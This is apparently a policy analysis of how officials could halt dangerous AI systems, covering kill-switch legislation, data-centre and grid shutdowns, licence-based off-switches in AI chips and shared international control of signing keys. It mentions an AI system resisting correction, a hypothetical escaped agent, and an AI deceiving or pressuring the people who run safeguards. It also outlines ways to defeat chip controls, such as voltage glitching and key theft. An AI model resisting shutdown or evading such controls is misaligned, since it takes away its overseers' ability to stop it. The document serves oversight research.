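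A new power to order halts would therefore have helped mostly with problems such as fraud and deepfakes, which the AI Kill Switch Act is not designed to address. For autonomous systems, the more common gap was the lack of a technical means of stopping them, which the bill's duty to maintain a shutdown capability does address. But there is little evidence on AI agents. The 30 autonomous systems that lacked a technical means of stopping included 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. Just two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

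The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been possible. Corrected for chance, their agreement on the second question was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez gives no agreement figure for the finding most relevant to lawmakers, the division between missing authority and missing technology.

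Perez also rechecked 24 cases, mostly difficult ones, in which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five. Two models from rival companies can evidently make the same mistake. He reports that his main results hold when he counts only the incidents on which both models agreed, which makes random coding errors a less likely explanation but does not rule out shared errors. The database also probably misses many systems that somebody stopped quietly before they did harm, so the true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops may be lower than 80 percent.

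### Would a dedicated statute help?

Lieu argues in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down AI models. The June order strengthens his case because it showed that officials will halt a model even without a law for that purpose. Just Security called the order further evidence that a more stable regulatory system is needed. Without a dedicated law, officials rely on laws written for other purposes, which may lack the safeguards a halt needs. The AI Kill Switch Act has gaps, but it would define the triggering incidents, set a deadline for reconsideration and name a court. For the Act to be fully effective, Congress would also have to stop officials from using export law to avoid its limits.

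In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who triggers a halt, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The House bill is clearest about who decides but vaguer about what gets shut off. Its measures cover the model and access to it, but not the servers, chips or power supply. Perez notes that the bill does not specify the order in which officials should apply its measures, although the wrong order could leave tasks half done.

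Their objection is strongest on when a halt is justified, because the bill defines loss of control far too broadly. Supporters can reply that this is a drafting problem. Congress could allow a halt only after serious harm or on strong evidence that it is imminent, which would still let the Secretary act before a disaster. But a definition narrow enough to prevent abuse might leave out an emergency that nobody foresaw. It would be safer to keep the trigger somewhat flexible and make the orders short-lived, as Perez proposes. Congress could then require stronger evidence to continue a halt than to begin one.

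In November, California and members of Congress put forward shutdown proposals, none of which is law. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that these proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, and asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures. The AI Kill Switch Act is weak on testing because it requires the government to verify a shutdown only after ordering one. California's proposal is better because developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Regular drills would also show which customers a halt would hurt.

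TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a government shutdown could interrupt businesses that rely on the models. The bill asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of a model. Good backups would mean wrongful halts do less harm, so officials could reasonably act on weaker evidence. They would also make necessary halts easier to order, since a Secretary who knows that hospitals can keep working has less reason to hesitate.

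Perez's proposals go beyond the House bill. He would require a working means of stopping an agent at every point where someone can halt it, and give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a halt. Because any halt can fail, he also wants backup ways to stop a system and plans to contain the damage. The bill requires some shutdown capabilities and lets the Secretary demand documents and testimony, but it does not include the emergency power he proposes over infrastructure, such as the servers that run AI systems. That power would let officials stop a system even when its developer refuses to or has lost control of it. But many companies may rely on the same infrastructure, so an official who misused the power could hurt many of them at once.

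## Cutting off computing power at the data centre

Even if officials had clear authority to order a shutdown, they would depend on the private companies that control the model, the servers, the building, the network and the power supply. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls each of these an "intervention level". Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with the technical control to carry out an order there.

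An owner can usually act narrowly or broadly. The guide's examples are disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre, and blocking one internet address or cutting the connections between many. The table compares narrow and broad actions for the rest of the chain.

| Company | Narrow action and what else it stops | Broad action and what else it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Close one customer's account, which also ends that customer's harmless uses | Withdraw the model, which cuts off every user |
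| Cloud provider | Revoke one agent's access keys, which may leave its legitimate tasks half done | Suspend a company's whole account, which may take down its website and records |
| Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip, which ends any other work on it | Shut down the building, which stops every tenant |
| Network operator | Block one internet address, which cuts off anyone else who uses it | Disconnect many addresses, which interrupts unrelated services |
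| Electric utility | Cut the supply to one data centre, which stops every tenant without backup power | Switch off part of the grid, which blacks out homes and hospitals |

Companies further from the AI model have cruder ways to halt it. A utility's narrowest action is about as broad as the data centre operator's broadest, and a utility usually knows how much electricity a building uses but not which models run there. Companies closer to the model can be much more precise. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce software product that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's entire account.

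Before ordering a halt, officials need to know where the incident comes from, how to stop it with the least disruption, who controls the mechanism for doing so and how to check that it worked. For a criminal misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an address may be enough. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several companies to take broader measures together. The campaign group ControlAI warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that it could take hours or days just to reach the right people at another company and persuade them to act.

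### Why US officials cannot just pull the plug

Electricity looks like the one thing an AI system cannot do without. Yet Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a dangerous system's power quickly enough. They place a power cut last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

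1. The developer or the company using the system detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from networks or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect it.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the power.

Every response can fail, for example because detection is unreliable. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, 20 went unnoticed in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time. Those results come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

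Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderately capable agent running in a known place. They do not base their case on a threat to civilisation, in which officials might simply ignore legal obstacles. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, while the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

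In this scenario the developer cannot switch the agent off, and nobody has a complete list of its accounts. The best remaining option is the data centre's operator, who can turn off the machines whatever their source of power. But the operator may refuse, be unreachable or be compromised too. Officials would then need a court order, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route when companies do not act voluntarily. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that the order might come too late.

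US electricity law has no procedure for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Authority is also divided between federal regulators, who oversee connections to the grid, and the states, which regulate data centres as end customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*. If an AI agent running in a Virginia data centre attacked hospitals in Oregon, the harm would occur outside the state with jurisdiction over the data centre.

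The federal government's emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep it flowing. Under federal rules reproduced by the grid operator PJM (2024), the Department of Energy can order the temporary connection of facilities, or the generation or delivery of electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reported that the department went further during a cold snap in January 2026, when it authorised PJM, which serves more than 67 million people from Chicago to Virginia, to direct data centres to switch to their own generators.

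In early July PJM warned data centres to be ready to switch from grid power within 15 minutes. PJM did not need them to switch, and Spotlight PA (2026) reported that month that neither PJM nor SPP, another grid operator with the same permission, had used that permission. Such an order can take a data centre off the grid quickly, but it is meant to save electricity for others while the data centre keeps working, so it would not stop an AI system inside.

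### Backup power and the risk to the grid

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, several legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power. They report two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after the grid connection failed.

Backup power can keep data centres running for days. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, part of Northern Virginia, the leading US region for data centres. The data centres it served used backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, who cites the state's environment department. On 22 July 2026, a power line fault in the same county made data centres briefly run their generators. About 3.8 gigawatts of demand left the grid, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator,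 as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. Most of that drop happened within seconds, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026).

An agent that does its damage in hours could finish long before the data centre's backup generators ran out of fuel. But backup power also limits abuse. If a utility cut off a data centre out of spite or under political pressure, the only effect for days might be a large fuel bill.

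Disconnecting several large data centres at once could also endanger everyone else on the grid, because power stations would suddenly produce far more electricity than customers were using. Gottlieb describes a 2024 incident in Virginia involving 1.5 gigawatts as a near blackout. PJM is considering standards that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, and Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon. Such standards need not prevent a deliberate halt, but halting several large data centres at once would require the grid operator's help to reduce supply at the same time.

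### What has to exist before an emergency

A government can shut down the right data centre only if it knows which one it is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists the measures governments would need to find out, and rates how ready each was in 2025. There was no technological obstacle to tracking chips through manufacturers and distributors, inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously. Concentrating AI chips in a small number of registered data centres would take significant effort. The least developed measure was chips that securely report their own location. Much of the delay is therefore institutional. Tracking also gets harder as more untracked chips enter use.

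A register of the largest data centres would still miss some places where a dangerous system might run. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can be done at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Governments could register smaller sites too, but they would then have to collect information about many more ordinary businesses.

Cloud providers could also check their customers' identities. In the Brown scenario, investigators would then have known whom to call, although the check would not have revealed the problem because the agent ran under its firm's verified account. The 2026 forum post *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector* suggests using energy regulation to make data centres disclose more about themselves. When a new data centre applies for a grid connection, a regulator could ask for an emergency contact and a tested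 shutdown plan. The post also argues that controls on energy would be a useful additional check because they would fail for different reasons than controls on software. Data centres that generate all their own electricity could avoid this check.

These preparations would speed up a halt without giving anyone new authority to order one. They would still change who has power, because officials could use a register meant for finding dangerous systems to find the machines of a company they want to threaten. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* concedes that its measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argues that governments would need much more intrusive measures if they waited until dangerous systems were in use.

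### Private vetoes and a central switch

Cloud providers, data centre operators and utilities can in practice block a halt, at least until a court overrules them. They have no public mandate to decide which AI systems keep running, and their interests may differ from the public's. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* argued in 2025 that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 show that a company sometimes will, but those pauses affected its own research. A data centre operator that shut down a tenant over a false alarm would lose rent and could face a lawsuit.

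The same companies can also halt a system without an official's request, and infrastructure providers carried out some of the stops that Perez counted. A customer who depends on one cloud provider has little protection against a wrongful halt, however many other companies are in the chain.

How much this division of control helps or hurts depends on whether the system runs in one data centre or many. Suppose each company independently acts in time in 80 percent of emergencies. If a system runs in one data centre, and its developer, cloud provider and data centre operator can each stop it, at least one of them will do so 99 percent of the time. If it runs in ten data centres with different operators, and all ten must act, they will succeed only 11 percent of the time. Now suppose each company also has an independent 5 percent chance of cutting off a harmless customer. A customer in one data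 centre faces a 14 percent chance that at least one of the three companies will cut it off, while a customer spread across ten faces practically no chance that all ten operators will.

Divided control therefore protects large companies that spread their work among suppliers far better than small ones. It gives the same protection to a dangerous system that is spread among suppliers. The 99 percent figure is also optimistic, because the companies may fail together. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive or pressure the people responsible for several of the safeguards at once.

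ControlAI wants governments to be able to stop several companies at once. An authority that could overrule every company in the chain would remove each company's veto, but its broadest orders would affect people with no connection to the emergency. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that US critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. Halting a whole data centre or cloud provider could therefore disrupt hospitals and utilities even if their electricity stayed on.

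The Department of Energy's use of its emergency powers shows that such an authority can act fast and stretch its mandate. In May 2025 the department ordered Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to keep an old coal plant open. The order came at the start of a holiday weekend, and the company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) puts the losses at over $100 million within a few months. It also reports that state and federal regulators had already found that the plant was not needed, and describes the order as unprecedented in several ways. Courts and regulators are still considering who should pay and whether the costs were justified.

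For the scenario in the Brown paper, a much narrower power would be more useful than control of the grid. A law could apply Perez's time-limited orders to data centre operators, requiring them to switch off particular machines. That would deal with an operator who refuses, and backup power would not matter because the operator controls the generators too. Other tenants could keep working. The law would also have to require someone to be on call, so that the operator could always be reached. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry it out.

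Orders to individual operators would not be enough to stop an AI system running in a great many places. This is the best argument for a central authority over networks or electricity, but even that might not work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds that a global internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and might still fail to stop the system.

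## Off-switches built into AI chips

Some researchers propose building an off-switch into AI chips, so that officials would not have to reach every data centre operator. A chip would stop unless its owner kept obtaining operating licences, digitally signed messages that each let the chip do a set amount of work. These licences are one type of hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or around an AI chip that checks or limits how the chip is used. Withholding licences could halt chips that nobody can find, but whoever issues the licences would also gain power over every chip that needs one.

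### How an operating licence works

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The holder of the private key signs a message with it, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Working out the private key from the public one is practically impossible, so a chip can reject forged licences even if everyone knows the public key it carries.

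Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a cycle that repeats for as long as the chip is in use:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the authoriser, the body that issues licences.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number, and the owner passes the licence back to the chip.
4. The chip checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
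5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance.
6. At zero, the chip stops working until it receives another licence.

Each licence is valid for only one random number, so an owner cannot use it twice. Restarting the chip does not help either, because the allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on.

This arrangement is default-off, meaning the chip does not run without a valid licence. An owner controls what reaches the chip and could block an "off" signal. A smuggler, for example, could disconnect the chip from the internet and shield the building against radio signals. Withholding a licence requires no signal, so it works even if the authoriser does not know where the chip is. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call default-off licensing the only reliable way to make a remote off-switch.

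A simple licence applies to a chip rather than to a particular AI model. To stop a dangerous agent running on rented chips, the authoriser has to identify those chips and refuse to license them, which also stops any other customer's work on them. The agent could also move to older chips that need no licence.

### Firmware or thousands of circuits

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a simpler version before the 2025 design, with licences checked in firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work) the chip may run. The chip accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than the last one accepted. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would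 use up in about six days.

Firmware's main advantage is that it could work on chips customers already own. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support licences within a year. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appears to have the necessary security features: it runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, it blocks a return to older versions, and it has some memory that outsiders cannot easily rewrite. But that memory may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, and the chip can write to each bit only once. If 100 bits are free and each licence uses one, a chip that works for five years needs licences lasting 18 days on average.

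Firmware is vulnerable to an attacker with physical access to the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attacker who installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the altered firmware can pass the check, and the attacker then controls the firmware, which is the only thing enforcing the licence.

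Petrie's 2025 design replaces that single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which the manufacturer would scatter across the chip. Each block generates its own random number, keeps its own allowance and does a small job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, and repeat this on thousands of other chips, whereas in most computer security an attacker needs to find only one gap.

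The blocks would take up little space on a chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Time is a much bigger obstacle, because the blocks have to be built into new chips and the leading chip designers would have to cooperate. A design flaw in the blocks could also stop chips whose owners have valid licences.

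### A second processor in a sealed box

Both of Petrie's designs can only turn a chip on or off. A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would add a guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor could inspect the data and instructions going in and out, so it could require a licence for a very large training run without restricting other work. It could also issue signed statements about the chip's work, which would let a developer prove, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing power without revealing anything else about the model.

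The guarantee processor cannot determine how people intend to use the results. Petrie and colleagues point out that looking for flaws in a computer system involves the same calculations whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors. If someone cut through it, sensors such as a fine conducting mesh in its walls would detect the damage, and the device would wipe its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip, for instance with a burst of excess voltage. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. The design keeps this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely and turn a temporary halt into a permanent one.

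Such an enclosure is difficult to build because it has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a modern AI chip without leaving an opening for tools. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into even the best existing enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because an attacker needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

| | What already exists | What is still a proposal | Estimated time |
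|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licences | Signed firmware and protection against older versions, on the H100 | The licence check and a body to issue licences | About a year |
| Security blocks | The standard circuits they would use | The blocks themselves and chips that contain them | Years to design and make, and longer to replace older chips |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures a chip's power use; sealed enclosures for encryption devices | A full guarantee processor and an enclosure suited to AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier AI, if built into new chips |

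The designers made these estimates themselves, and the flexHEG estimate counts from when a manufacturer begins serious work. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster but easier to undo.

### Power lies in the signing key

Whoever controls the private key can halt a chip by declining to sign a licence for it, and restart it by signing again. The chip's owner cannot overrule a refusal. Petrie does not specify who should control the key but advises against chip manufacturers, which might approve too many licences to avoid bad publicity. Several regulators or states could share control of the key.

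A manufacturer would still have considerable power through the separate key it uses to sign firmware, since it could release firmware that ignores licences or demands them more often. FlexHEG devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Whoever signs the updates could then halt every device by not issuing one, even if somebody else issues the licences.

A thief with the licence key could approve any chip that accepts licences signed with it, and the authoriser might not notice, because the thief's licences would look the same as real ones. Replacing the key would be hard. Petrie's 2025 design builds the public key into the circuit, where nobody can change it. In the firmware design, an update could replace the public key, but an owner who benefits from the theft has no reason to install the update.

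Petrie therefore suggests giving each batch of chips a different key. With ten equal batches, a thief who stole one key could free only a tenth of the chips. This works only if the authoriser stores the keys separately, since a thief who reached all ten in one place could still free every chip. It is also hard to combine with building the key into the circuit, because the manufacturer would have to alter the circuit for each batch.

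If an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy of the private key, nobody could issue another licence, and all the chips that relied on the key would stop once their allowances ran out. With the public key built into the circuit, nobody could ever reverse this wrongful halt.

Backups in different places protect against destruction, but each one gives thieves another target. Suppose each copy or part of a key has a 1 percent chance of theft and a 5 percent chance of destruction each year, all independent. Keeping three complete copies instead of one cuts the chance of losing them all from 5 percent to about 0.01 percent, but raises the chance that a thief gets one from 1 to 3 percent. If the authoriser instead splits the key into three parts, any two of which can sign, the chance of theft is 0.03 percent and the chance of loss is 0.7 percent, both lower than with a single copy. Petrie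 recommends this kind of shared control, along with encrypted backups and specialised hardware for storing keys.

An attacker could forge licences without stealing the key if the signature method itself turned out to be weak. A future quantum computer, for example, might be able to do this. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security block on each chip, with different signature methods and some that use no cryptography. An attacker who broke one method would still face the other blocks.

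### How long should a licence last?

Chips can also lose contact with the authoriser because of a cable fault, a cyberattack or a war. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact by satellite or to carry the licences on a storage device. But a chip receives no new licence during either an outage or a refusal, so any reserve of licence time that keeps it working through an outage will also keep it working after the authoriser decides to halt it.

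A hypothetical data centre runs 10,000 chips continuously. Each chip gets a new licence when its old one runs out, and the expiry dates are spread evenly. The table compares what happens when the authoriser stops renewing licences with what happens when the connection fails for three days.

| Licence length | Average delay before a chip halts | Longest delay | Chips that stop during the outage | Average working time lost per chip |
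|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | All | 2.5 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 43% | 15 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 10% | 3.6 hours |

With daily licences, the data centre loses the equivalent of 25,000 days of work by one chip when its connection is down for three days. Monthly licences reduce the loss to 1,500 days, but a dangerous system could keep using some of its chips for up to a month. These averages may understate the damage from an outage, because a large training run can fail when only some of its chips stop. For the same reason, a deliberate halt may disrupt such a run well before the last licence expires.

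Renewing early does not avoid the trade-off. If the authoriser issues weekly licences and renews them daily, a three-day outage does no harm, but every halt takes about a week to take effect. Under the firmware design, owners could also save unused licences and keep running long after the authoriser stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests issuing new licences only after a chip supplies signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones.

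Even daily licences are far too slow to stop an AI agent that is breaking into computers. A halt by the developer or the data centre would take effect sooner. Licences are more useful against slower dangers, such as a secret training run on smuggled chips or an owner who defies an order for months. An authoriser could shorten licences when the danger rises, but the change would reach each chip only after its existing licence ran out.

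A wrongful halt would do less harm if chips without a licence could still do some work. Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow certain uses, such as running approved models or working in small groups of chips. They compare it to a bill of rights because the authoriser could not take these uses away. A hospital could then keep running an approved model even if it lost its connection or a vindictive official withheld its licence. But nobody could reliably fix a loophole later, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous.

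### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building off-switches into them. Its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* declares that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The company points out that its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, it regards built-in controls as permanent flaws that would weaken security and trust, and prefers software features that users control.

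CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the post also cites the Clipper Chip. In the 1990s, the US government planned for its agencies to hold the keys to these encryption chips so that they could listen to calls.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to be so emphatic, because customers who suspect that Washington can switch off their chips have good reason to buy elsewhere. The post came after the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The regulator demanded documents about what it called a backdoor in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed.

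Supporters of licences can answer the charge about backdoors fairly well. The authoriser has no access to the chip and can only withhold a message that the owner would otherwise deliver to it. Unlike the Clipper Chip, the chip in Petrie's main design stores no secret that could expose anyone's data. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree. A licence rule could exclude medical scanners by applying only to the powerful chips in AI data centres.

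Nvidia has a stronger case when it objects to a single point of control. Thousands of security blocks guard against a chip's owner, but not against someone who steals or misuses the signing key. Publishing the design does not solve this either. A Chinese buyer who inspected every circuit could confirm that the chip was not spying, but it would still depend on whoever held the key.

Petrie argues that manufacturers might accept licences if doing so let them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Some of those customers might prefer a chip with an off-switch to no chip. But the offer becomes less attractive as those customers gain access to good alternatives. A licence scheme also cannot halt chips made without it.

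### Checking where a chip is

The US Congress is much closer to requiring location checks than off-switches. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department write rules requiring either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The act is meant to catch smuggling to China. On 9 December 2026 it was not yet law, but the House had included it in the final version of the annual defence bill. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

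The drafted Act provides for checking a chip's location through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. For a signal check, a computer in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower and less regular, so the result usually shows only which country the chip is in. A smuggler who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could use another device to answer from a permitted country, so these checks also benefit from tamper-proof hardware.

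The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

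Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips. It relies on server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This shows that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate. A smuggler would not run the software, although the missing data could prompt an inspection.

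A location check gives officials evidence but does not stop a chip from working. If a chip turns up in the wrong country, they can investigate the buyer or block further sales. A US lawmaker's earlier proposal combined location checks with restrictions on starting the chip, TweakTown reported in 2025.

A location check can also serve as an off-switch. If a chip must confirm its location with another computer before it can work, whoever runs that computer can halt the chip by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest two protections against this abuse. The chips could send their requests anonymously, so that nobody could single out a particular chip, and they could accept answers from computers in several countries.

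## Dividing control of chips among states

A government that alone held the signing key for AI chips could halt them worldwide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the main objection to remote off-switches, because many states would reject "a single point of geopolitical leverage". Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how several states could hold this power jointly. They assume sealed flexHEG chips, which no manufacturer makes yet. States could share the power to write rules that every chip enforces, the power to license particular chips, or both.

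### Signing the rules

In their basic scheme, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, each with its own key:

1. A chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.
2. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules by then, a majority of them can extend the old ones.
4. If no majority does so, the chips lock down.

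The expiry date forces owners to install stricter rules that they would rather ignore. Letting a majority of approvers extend the date prevents a single approver from refusing to sign anything and letting the world's chips lock until the others give in. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips would be most tempted to make that threat, because only its rivals' chips would stop.

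Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one state to use the rules for its own political ends, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI delay new limits. Suppose four approvers would support a new limit on training once they put the yearly chance of a disaster above 1, 2, 5 and 20 percent, respectively. The limit can't pass until the fourth approver's estimate exceeds 20 percent, and adding approvers can raise that threshold but not lower it. Loosening a rule also requires every approver's consent, so the most cautious one can keep a limit in force long after the other three want to drop it. Unanimity therefore tends to preserve the rules a scheme begins with, which means missing necessary halts if those rules are loose and prolonging unnecessary ones if they are strict.

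Extending the rules takes a majority, which is three of the four approvers, so any two can lock every chip by refusing to extend them. Letting one approver extend the rules alone would remove that threat, but a state could then sign a stricter rule in public while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove which rules they are running, though a government could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. They also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that cannot sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to later research.

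States could instead vote on rules, with a rule passing if at least k of n states approve it. If three of four states can change the rules, no single state can block a necessary restriction, but three can also combine against the fourth. They can do this without naming it, by slowing down a type of chip or model that only the fourth state uses much, perhaps to force a leading developer to share its technology.

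A state is safe from this only if it can block a rule alone, which takes n − k + 1 votes when passing a rule requires k of n votes. If seven of ten votes are required, blocking takes four, so at most two states can be safe. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a blocking share, which would in effect make them approvers. Other states might prefer voting because it lets them restrain a country that is pulling far ahead.

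### One licence or four

Unlike a rule, which applies to everyone, a licence lets its issuer single out one owner. Aarne and Petrie discuss two licence schemes. In the first, a licence from any one major state is enough to run a chip, so the chip is disabled only if all of them refuse. In the second, each bloc can disable the others' chips, so every bloc has a veto, as though a chip needed a licence from each.

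The table shows results for four blocs that each refuse a licence in 80 percent of emergencies and 5 percent of other cases, independently of one another. The last column assumes that the owner's bloc always grants a licence.

| Licences a chip needs | Refusals that halt it | Halted in an emergency | Halted otherwise | Halted in an emergency if its own bloc always signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 41% | almost never | never |
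| 2 | 3 | 82% | 0.05% | 51% |
| 3 | 2 | 97% | 1.4% | 90% |
| 4 | 1 | 99.8% | 18.5% | 99.2% |

The last column is probably the most realistic, since governments will usually license their own leading companies. If one licence is enough, nobody can halt a major bloc's chips against its wishes. The scheme then works only against owners whom no bloc will protect, such as terrorists or smugglers. It still guards well against abuse, because a company that has offended one government can get its licence from another.

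If a chip needs all four licences, a dangerous system is very unlikely to keep running, but almost one ordinary decision in five ends in a wrongful halt. Each bloc also gains bargaining power, which is partly the purpose. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to threaten vetoes to make leading states slow down or share technology, but they do not expect blocs to use their vetoes regularly.

Fear of retaliation would restrain some blocs more than others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China had about 15 percent. If each disabled all of the other's chips, the United States would lose about five times as much computing power as China. China's threat would therefore be more credible, and the United States would have little reason to accept the scheme.

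If chips need licences from three of the four blocs, no bloc can protect its own companies alone, and no single rival can halt them. This compromise no longer holds if the blocs form two rival alliances of two, because either alliance can halt the other's chips by refusing both of its licences. Requiring only two licences would instead let either alliance keep its own chips running whatever the other does.

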